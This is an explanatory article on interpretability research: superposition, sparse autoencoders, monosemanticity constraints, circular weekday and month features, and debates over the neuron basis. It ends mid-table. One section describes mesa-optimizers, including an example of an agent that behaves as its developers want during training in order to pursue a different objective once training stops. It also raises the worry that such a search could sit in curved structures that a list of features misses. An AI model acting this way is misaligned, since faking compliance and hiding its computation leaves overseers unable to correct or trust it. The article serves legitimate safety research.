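# Curved and multi-dimensional representations in neural networks, and what monosemanticity constraints do to them

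## Features, superposition and the constraints meant to make networks readable

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training process but do not write the resulting program. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what the weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess.

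A neural network is hard to take apart because it has no obvious parts. Researchers usually treat directions in a high-dimensional space as the parts, with one direction per concept. But they have also found concepts that networks represent along circles, spirals and other curves, and they disagree about how to interpret these curves. The disagreement matters for safety because several methods for making networks readable assume that each concept is a direction.

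### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in many experiments, this list has 768 entries. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, these 768 numbers fix a point in a 768-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work much as they do on paper. A direction in this space is given by a fixed set of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, the dot product, which measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

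At certain points the network applies a simple function to each entry separately, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An entry that goes through such a function is called a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the function makes the axes of the space special, so there is some reason for concepts to line up with them during training. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reads from and adds to. Rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would give an equivalent model, so a single entry of the stream need not mean anything by itself.

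A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French or that a string of code opened with a double quote. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties that humans understand would exclude whatever a protein-folding model has learned that chemists have not. They settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some set. This more neutral definition has the advantage of not assuming what shape a feature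 takes.

### The linear representation hypothesis is two claims

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

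Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into two parts, and the split is worth keeping. The one-direction claim holds that each feature is a single direction, with the strength of the feature given by the distance along it. The sparse-sum claim holds that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features out of a very large stock. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts both into one line:

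$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, with $d$ entries. The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns, each the direction of one feature, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present. These strengths are nonnegative, and at most $K$ are nonzero.

The claim that each feature is a single direction and the claim that only a few features are active at once can each fail while the other holds. A network might store the day of the week as a point in a plane and still build its activation vectors by adding up a few such points, which would make only the one-direction claim false. It is also possible that every feature is a direction but hundreds are active at once, which is why *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states sparsity as a separate hypothesis.

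The main theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is efficiency. A typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated code takes several layers to unpack. Elhage and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. Whether a feature is stored as a direction is also a separate question from how easily it can be read. In an example from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet a later layer can recover both features without error. It reads the cat feature along a direction at right angles to "happy", and the happy feature along a direction at right angles to "cat".

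Whether a representation looks linear depends heavily on which feature researchers test for. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network tracked the board relative to the player about to move, and linear probes (simple classifiers that read along fixed directions) told "my disc" from "your disc" with 99% accuracy. Researchers had first tested for black against white discs, where linear probes reached only 62–75%, which looks like evidence against linearity. Anyone who claims to have found a nonlinear representation has to rule out the possibility that they tested for the wrong feature.

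Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. One well-established circular feature is enough to refute the strong version. Lee and colleagues complain that most of the literature relies on the weak version, which nothing refutes. They propose that any claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the feature is merely readable from the activations or whether the network uses it to produce its output.

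The one-direction claim matters in practice for methods such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream during a run. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and found that it worked more reliably when the training examples for a behaviour pointed the same way. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. That fits the results, though the examples could also point in different directions because they are noisy.

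### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A $d$-dimensional space can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more than $d$ features by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles.

A network can represent three features in two dimensions by setting their directions 120 degrees apart: $W_1 = (1, 0)$, $W_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $W_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 0.8, the activation vector is $(0.8, 0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The two negative values are interference, meaning nonzero readings for absent features. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the readout is 0.8, 0, 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readout is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right features but at half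 their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel, so both the vector and the readout are zero.

So superposition helps when features are rare. If each of the three occurs independently in 1% of inputs, then among the inputs that contain any of them, only about one in a hundred contains more than one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

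The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles rises exponentially with the dimension of the space, but the usable number is smaller. Elhage and colleagues take bounds on it from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. When the share of active features stays fixed, the usable number grows only in proportion to the dimension, by a factor that increases as that share falls. They worked with synthetic data, where the true features are known, and cautioned that the tidy geometry might not carry over to real models.

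### Monosemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) measured how monosemantic a neuron is by activating each feature alone, then dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

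In the discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith treats monosemanticity and the linear representation hypothesis as logically independent, though they are easy to confuse. A network could store understandable concepts in a format more complicated than directions, or it could store directions that mean nothing to a human reader.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo superposition after training. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a much longer list of strengths of which only a few differ from zero, and rebuilds $x$ from those. As Engels and colleagues write it, training minimises

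$$\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The encoder matrix $E$ produces the strengths. The columns of the decoder matrix $D$ are the learned directions, and the sum of these directions, weighted by their strengths, is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts how many strengths are above zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE should accept in order to use one direction fewer. A count changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot handle, so in practice a smoother penalty such as the sum of the strengths takes its place.

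The design of an SAE builds in both parts of the theory above. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) matches the decoder's weighted sum to the linear representation hypothesis, and the use of more directions than the space has dimensions to superposition. An SAE therefore returns a list of directions whatever shape the data have, so getting such a list is not evidence that the network itself uses directions.

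### The constraints and what they achieve

A monosemanticity constraint is any penalty, architecture or training rule meant to give each neuron or direction one meaning. Some constraints keep most neurons inactive by penalizing total activation, using a softmax-based activation function, or starting with negative biases so that neurons fire only on a strong match. Others force most weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Mixture-of-experts models divide a layer into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) imposes sparsity on a description of the model's activations without changing the model itself.

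The silent-neuron approach works very well in toy models. Jermyn and colleagues compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them. Depending on the learning rate, training produced mostly polysemantic or mostly monosemantic solutions, with the same error. In the cleanest run, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting the biases near −1 reliably led to monosemantic solutions on this task, though a harder one needed further adjustments. Even very monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 neurons that responded to most features at once. The method also needs more neurons than features, so if a language model has millions of features, it would need even more neurons.

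The evidence for sparse weights comes from small but real language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each update, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, and the one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Weight-sparse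 models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models.

One of the circuits Gao and colleagues studied represented a graded quantity rather than a yes-or-no concept. It controlled whether the model closed a Python list with one bracket or two. The model averaged an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and wrote the result to a single channel of the residual stream, where its magnitude represented the depth of nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, also in ordinary models of similar ability. So even under about as strict a constraint as anyone has trained with, a feature still carried graded information in its magnitude, though in this case the information lay along one axis, where a reader could find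 it.

The case that mixture-of-experts models need less superposition is mostly theoretical. Superposition saves neurons, but developers are limited by computation. If most experts are inactive on any given token, a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less need to pack features together.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

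Suppose a network places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle in some plane of its activation space, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and each following day 51.4 degrees further around. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62. Every other single axis leaves some days crowded together or out of order, but two axes are enough to separate all seven. The circle also makes arithmetic easy because adding three days is the same rotation from any starting day, so three days after Friday comes out as Monday with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues found weekday circles in GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

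People who call such a finding nonlinear may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the feature is multi-dimensional. Its value takes two or more numbers to state, and no rotation of the axes splits it into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude may well fail this test, because a place can have almost any combination of the two, so they would be two separate features. The coordinates of a weekday pass it, because knowing one narrows the day to at most two possibilities.

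A second meaning is that the values lie on a curve or, more generally, a smooth surface, usually called a feature manifold. This is a stronger claim than "multi-dimensional", because a multi-dimensional feature could also fill a whole patch of the plane. It also implies that the points between the named values are meaningful. Chris Olah suggests a test for this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days lie on a continuous curve rather than at seven separate points.

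The third meaning, the radical one, is that features do not add. For Olah, a representation is linear if the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and if a stronger feature is the same vector made longer. The weekday circle can obey both rules. The network can add Tuesday's point to the vector for "this text is in French" to represent a Tuesday in a French text, and a fainter Tuesday is a point nearer the centre. A circle can thus be nonlinear in the first two senses and linear in this one. Engels and colleagues concede this in a footnote, after an earlier version of their paper set off an argument about it. Lee and colleagues list a case that does break the rules, in gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads text step by step. There, a token's position is stored in concentric layers, so distance from the centre stands for position, and stretching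 a vector changes what it means.

Interpretability methods depend much more on features being additive than on their being one-dimensional. Olah expects most methods to need little change if features turn out to have several dimensions. If features do not add, however, he says it is "back to the drawing board", because even the meaning of a weight becomes an open question again.

### Mesa-optimizers, and structure that is not a direction

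One reason to want readable networks is that training might produce a network that itself searches through possible actions, plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named such a network a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

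Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, which behaviour alone does not reveal. A bottle cap keeps water in very well without searching for anything, and a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective may behave perfectly for as long as doing so serves that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid. It goes through two training rounds, then three more in which nobody modifies it. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once, because training then changes its objective. If it goes to corner A during training, as its developers want, it can reach B three times afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the limited interpretability of networks made it hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer.

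Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all the features of a model, because only a complete list would support the claim that some kind of harmful computation is absent. In a monosemantic network, each neuron has one meaning, so a list of the neurons is also a list of the features. A learned search has to keep its candidates, their scores and its objective somewhere, and in such a network an inspector could hope to find neurons that represent each of these. Jermyn and colleagues, including Hubinger, give the more general motive that monosemantic neurons are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues come closer to the specific worry when they suggest building sparse models to stand in for ordinary ones on narrow topics such as deception and goal-seeking.

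Hubinger and colleagues argued that pressure towards simplicity favours mesa-optimizers, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. They named sparse connections as one source of this pressure. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it experimentally. If it is right, sparse connections might make a network easier to read but also more likely to contain a search procedure.

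The other difficulty is that none of the constraints measures how directions are arranged. An activation penalty adds up the activity of neurons, weight sparsity counts connections, and an SAE counts directions. Suppose seven neurons read the weekday circle, each pointing at a different day with a bias of −0.7. Every neuron gives 0.3 on its own day and zero on the other six, so all seven get a perfect score on the ratio that Jermyn and colleagues use. An inspector would see seven clean day detectors, but could not tell from their labels whether later layers use them one by one or do arithmetic by rotating the underlying circle.

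Representing weekdays on a circle is harmless. The worry is that a learned search could represent its candidates or scores on a similar shape, so that a list of features could be complete and still leave out the computation that matters. None of the work above shows a network doing this, and a circle in a plane is easy to see for anyone who looks at the right two dimensions. How serious the worry is depends on what the curved structures are, whether networks compute with them, and what happens to them when a constraint pushes towards one meaning per direction.

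## The view that curved structures are families of linear features

The simplest interpretation of the weekday circle is that each day is a separate feature with its own direction, and the circle appears only when someone plots all seven together. If that is right, the linear representation hypothesis can account for curved structures with little more than a change of wording, and a complete list of directions would already cover them.

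### One point at a time

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) distinguishes a concept manifold, which covers everything a concept could be, from the instance in a particular input. The days of the week may not fit along one line, but a given input usually contains one of them, and a linear classifier can separate that point from the others. Vompa extends the argument to numbers, which some models place on a helix, and treats "Friday the second" as a combination of a few active features.

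The geometry supports this view. A circle curves outwards everywhere, so a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. On the weekday circle, a neuron with a suitable bias can fire on Monday alone. Separation is even easier in high-dimensional spaces. Vompa cites theorems showing that a hyperplane can almost always separate any one point of a random set from the others, even when the set grows exponentially with the dimension.

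The margin shrinks quickly as the points get closer together, though. Along Monday's direction, the nearest days fall short of Monday by 0.38. With all 365 days of the year on one circle, the nearest dates would fall short by only 0.00015, a difference that a little noise would hide. To separate the dates this way, a network would have to bend the circle into more dimensions.

The cut also requires that only one day be present at a time. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector of length 1.25 that points exactly in Tuesday's direction. This may not matter in practice, since a token rarely represents two weekdays at once, but a list of seven separate features leaves out this relationship between the weekdays.

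Such a list also leaves out the order of the days. If Tuesday and Friday swapped places on the circle, all seven detectors would work as well as before, but the circle would no longer support arithmetic by rotation.

A defender of the linear view can reasonably answer that the feature directions preserve the order of the days, even if the labels don't. Neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22 and days three apart have −0.90, so anyone who computes these numbers can recover the order. But this takes more work than reading a list of features, because the inspector has to compare features with each other and know which seven of perhaps a hundred thousand to compare.

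Vompa discusses the distinction between instance and concept but reports no experiment on weekdays. Vompa also hypothesizes that networks store basic features linearly and compute more complicated properties over successive layers, but calls the connection between the paper's mathematics and real language models speculative.

### Room for a direction per instance

If every weekday, date and number is a feature of its own, a model needs a great many features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out how much room there is. A layer has $d$ neurons and a stock of $m$ features, of which any input activates at most $k$, with strengths between −1 and 1. The layer stores the list of strengths $z$ linearly, as $Az$. Each feature also has one fixed reading direction, which is a column of a second matrix $B$. The requirement is that every reading be correct to within an error $\varepsilon$,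 for every permitted combination of features:

$$\lVert B^{\top}Az - z\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The main theorems give nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of neurons needed. Up to constants that depend on $\varepsilon$, $k^2\log m$ neurons are enough, and at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. If the decoder can use any algorithm instead of a fixed direction, older results from compressed sensing reduce the requirement to $k\log\frac{m}{k}$. Linear storage alone therefore takes few neurons, and most of the neurons are needed to make linear reading possible.

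The proof that $k^2\log m$ is enough fills each direction with random entries of $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and uses the same direction for storing and reading. Any two directions are then nearly at right angles. If every pair has a dot product smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together disturb any reading by less than $\varepsilon$. With ten active features, a tolerated error of 0.5 and a 99% chance that the random draw works, the formula in the proof gives about 26,000 neurons for a million features and about 48,000 for a trillion. The number of active features matters much more than the total. With 20 active instead of ten, the formula gives about 103,000 neurons for a million features.

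The proof of the lower limit uses the table $B^{\top}A$, whose entries give the response of each reading direction to each feature. This table has to be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere, yet its rank is at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a table cannot have low rank, which implies that every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. By a counting argument, some feature then has at least $2k$ interfering partners, and at least $k$ of them shift its reading in the same direction. Activating those $k$ together makes the reading wrong. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help, because the same lower limit holds when the reader only has to decide whether each feature is present.

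A guarantee for every combination is a strong requirement, and 26,000 neurons is several times the width of many current models. Vompa requires only that the readings are probably right for a given set of active features, with directions drawn at random. A number of dimensions proportional to $k\log m$ is then enough, or about 1,500 in the example above, again for a 99% chance of success and ignoring noise.

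Limited capacity is therefore a poor reason to expect curves. A model of ordinary width could give every calendar date its own direction, provided that few features are active at once. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that any model uses it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also leaves open how much a network could store with multi-dimensional or nonlinear features, so it offers no comparison with curves. It points out that a layer has only as many reading directions as neurons, far fewer than the features it could read, which suggests that layers do more than pick out features one by one.

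The weekday circle does not meet the theorem's requirement. If all storage and reading directions have length at most 1 and the error is at most 0.1, a further result in the paper limits the cosine between two storage directions to about 0.55, but neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine of 0.62. Seven days in a plane are therefore not seven linearly readable features in this strict sense, though they could be if each day also had a component outside the plane. Two dimensions are enough for the circle because a threshold can remove the errors from the readings, which works only when one day is present at a time.

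The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the order of the days can be recovered from their angles. If the vectors are allowed to be longer, one can add one shared vector to every storage direction and a different shared vector to every reading direction, and still read the features correctly. All the storage directions then point almost the same way. Angles between features reflect the model's geometry only if something, such as a limit on length, rules out this kind of shift.

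Real models may also not need features to be linearly readable. Vompa notes that transformers can decode features in several steps, so they could pack features too densely for any fixed direction to read. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. Replacing the layer's activations with the output of a standard one-step SAE raised the model's loss by 0.100, while an SAE that picks out features one after another in 32 steps raised it by 0.041. A different multi-step design did worse than the standard one when it ran for 8 or 16 steps, so extra steps don't always help. A better encoder might also find better approximations regardless of what the model itself does. The features in all these designs add up linearly, so the results cast doubt only on the assumption of one-step reading.

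### Atomic features

Even if the space has room for the directions, the choice of directions could be arbitrary. One can describe the points of a plane with any pair of axes, or with seven directions from the origin. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that sparsity removes most of this freedom.

The argument starts from $f(x) = Az(x)$, with $M$ directions of which at most $K$ are active, and adds two conditions. The first is that different lists of $K$ strengths always give clearly different activation vectors. The other, called richness, is that for every group of $K$ features there are inputs that use only that group, in such varied proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Now take a rival description that is also exact and also keeps different lists apart. The theorem says that the rival must be the same set of features in a different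 order if it satisfies any one of these:

- it has the same number of directions and the same limit on active features;
- it has a lower limit on active features;
- it has fewer directions, and a limit on active features below $2K$.

The paper calls the features of such a description atomic. It gives the informal example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins a single word for the two. This saves a word until the person sees a tree alone and has to say something like "treepavement, no pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" allow shorter descriptions in the long run.

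The theorem is conditional and does not show that a sparse linear description exists. The paper acknowledges this, and also that such a strong conclusion might count as evidence against its starting hypothesis. For curves, the problem is the richness condition. If Monday and Tuesday never occur together, no input uses a group that contains both, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when instances of one concept exclude each other.

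A later theorem in the same paper is closer to the weekday case. It covers families in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is, and only one child is active at a time, as with "weekday" and "Monday". A large enough SAE should then recover when the parent and each child are active, but their directions are not unique. Subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's and raising the parent's strength to compensate leaves the sum unchanged. The angle between the Monday and Tuesday directions is therefore not fixed until the direction they share is removed.

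The paper tested the theory's predictions on two large models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Smaller SAEs should find the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

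This is good evidence that SAE directions are less arbitrary than many researchers had thought, but it bears less on circles. The theory gives each feature one direction and a nonnegative strength, so it can represent a circle only as a set of separate atoms, and none of the tests checks whether some atoms belong together. A circle with seven occupied points would presumably also produce seven stable directions.

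Researchers who believe in basic units also disagree about what those units are. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* presents a separate theory, in which atoms must explain the model's activity accurately and remain stable across texts. The paper finds that neither neurons nor SAE features fully meet both requirements, and proposes a method for finding better units in Gemma and Llama models.

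### The return to neurons

Neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately, offer another argument for the view that directions suffice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each such neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Whatever an MLP layer writes there, including a circle, is therefore a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths. This is true by construction, so the interesting claim is that the individual terms of the sum have meanings people can understand.

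For years, the evidence suggested that individual neurons were poor units for interpreting a model. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Results like this led the field to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

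The wider argument began in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broad concepts, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated ones. In larger versions, these split into narrower concepts, such as particular kinds of car. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

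These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they vary with what counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, since researchers could know what most parts do separately without knowing how they work together.

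*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

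In a reply covering more models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The figure of 320 in 4,096 (7.8%) also counts only the chosen experts and leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

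*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. As models grew, these neurons also became more numerous but made up a smaller share. The number matters more than the share for anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction. An account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 terms, and any curve that some of them formed together would be easy to miss.

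Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Judged by what it writes, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to follow a feature through the network.

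The neuron results don't directly address curved representations. Cammarata's percentages count the jobs of single neurons, so they don't show whether the jobs of several neurons form a circle. Tigges and colleagues mention manifolds in activation space as something that might have been the meaningful units if neurons had failed, then test neurons one at a time. Shone and Dunlap answer objections about unrelated inputs, changes between layers and facts spread over many neurons. A clean neuron can also look much like one that responds to a point on a curve. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and counts such responses as offshoots of one job. A neuron that responds to Monday's point on a circle would also respond weakly to Tuesday and Sunday, and would be counted as clean for the same reason.

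Tigges and colleagues set these same weak responses to zero and showed that, averaged over the text they used, a model can do without most of them. The effect on the rare inputs where the order of the days matters is less clear. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a broader objection of this kind, noting that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small average loss on ordinary text gives little reassurance about such situations.

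In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in their MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, clean neurons are weak evidence about how features are organised in the residual stream, where the weekday circles were found.

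## The view that features are low-dimensional shapes that add together

Another way to interpret the weekday circle is as one feature that needs two dimensions. On this view, an activation vector is still a sum of a few features, so most of the reasoning about superposition still applies, but some terms in the sum are points on a circle or another curve instead of multiples of a fixed direction. This is more than a choice of words only if one two-dimensional feature really differs from several one-dimensional ones.

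### When a feature does not split

Engels and colleagues base the difference on whether the feature splits into simpler ones. Plot every value of the feature as a point, rotate and shift the axes in any way, and divide the coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes makes the two groups statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. It is also reducible if some choice of axes shows the points to be a mixture:

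$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

The symbol $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, so a share $w$ of the points lies in a space with fewer dimensions, and the rest lie elsewhere. This describes two features that never occur together, such as two dog breeds, if a network stores each breed on its own axis. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

Suppose seven equally common weekdays are spaced 51.4 degrees apart on the unit circle, with Monday at $(1,0)$. The horizontal coordinate has only four different values, but the vertical one has seven, so the vertical coordinate determines the day and therefore the horizontal coordinate. Each coordinate gives 1.95 bits of information about the other. Independent coordinates would give zero, and no rotation of the axes brings the figure below 1.95.

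Under a strict reading of the mixture condition, seven exact points count as a mixture. A line through Thursday and Friday contains two of the seven points, so axes laid along that line put two-sevenths of the cases at $b=0$. A continuous circle does not have this problem, because a line meets it in at most two of its infinitely many points.

Engels and colleagues replace the strict test with two scores. The separability index is the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other, under the rotation that makes this number smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that a thin band can cover, where "thin" means within a tenth of the points' typical distance from the band's centre line. For the ideal weekday circle, the mixture index is 0.29. If each day had its own axis at right angles to the others, six of the seven days would be at zero on Monday's axis, and the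 index would be 0.86. The scores therefore distinguish a circle from seven separate directions only by degree. The weekday points in GPT-2 small scored 0.48 on the mixture index and 0.95 bits on the separability index, which makes them less clearly irreducible than the ideal circle.

### Finding circles by clustering

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with SAEs, even though SAEs represent each feature as a single direction. Two directions could reconstruct a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large SAE should instead learn many directions around the circle, each covering one part of it. Neighbouring directions would then have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), so a group of similar directions may indicate a single multi-dimensional feature.

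For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time, which removes everything else the text contains, and plotted the results along their principal components. They looked at about 500 clusters by eye and found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. A ranking that combined the two scores placed these 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The ranking is somewhat sensitive to how the scores are combined, since another method put the months 105th.

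Mistral 7B had too many directions for this method, so the researchers linked each of the 65,536 directions in layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 and recognised only the weekdays and the months. The circles included some points between the usual names, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

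Engels and colleagues found only five shapes in about 2,500 clusters. They say they don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them. They also suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone rather than a flat circle, because the first principal component usually tracked how strongly the feature was active, and stronger points lay further from the centre.

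### Arithmetic with days and months

A circle in a plot could merely reflect how the concept occurs in text. To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" for every combination of the seven days of the week and seven durations, and did the same for the twelve months.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
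|---|---|---|
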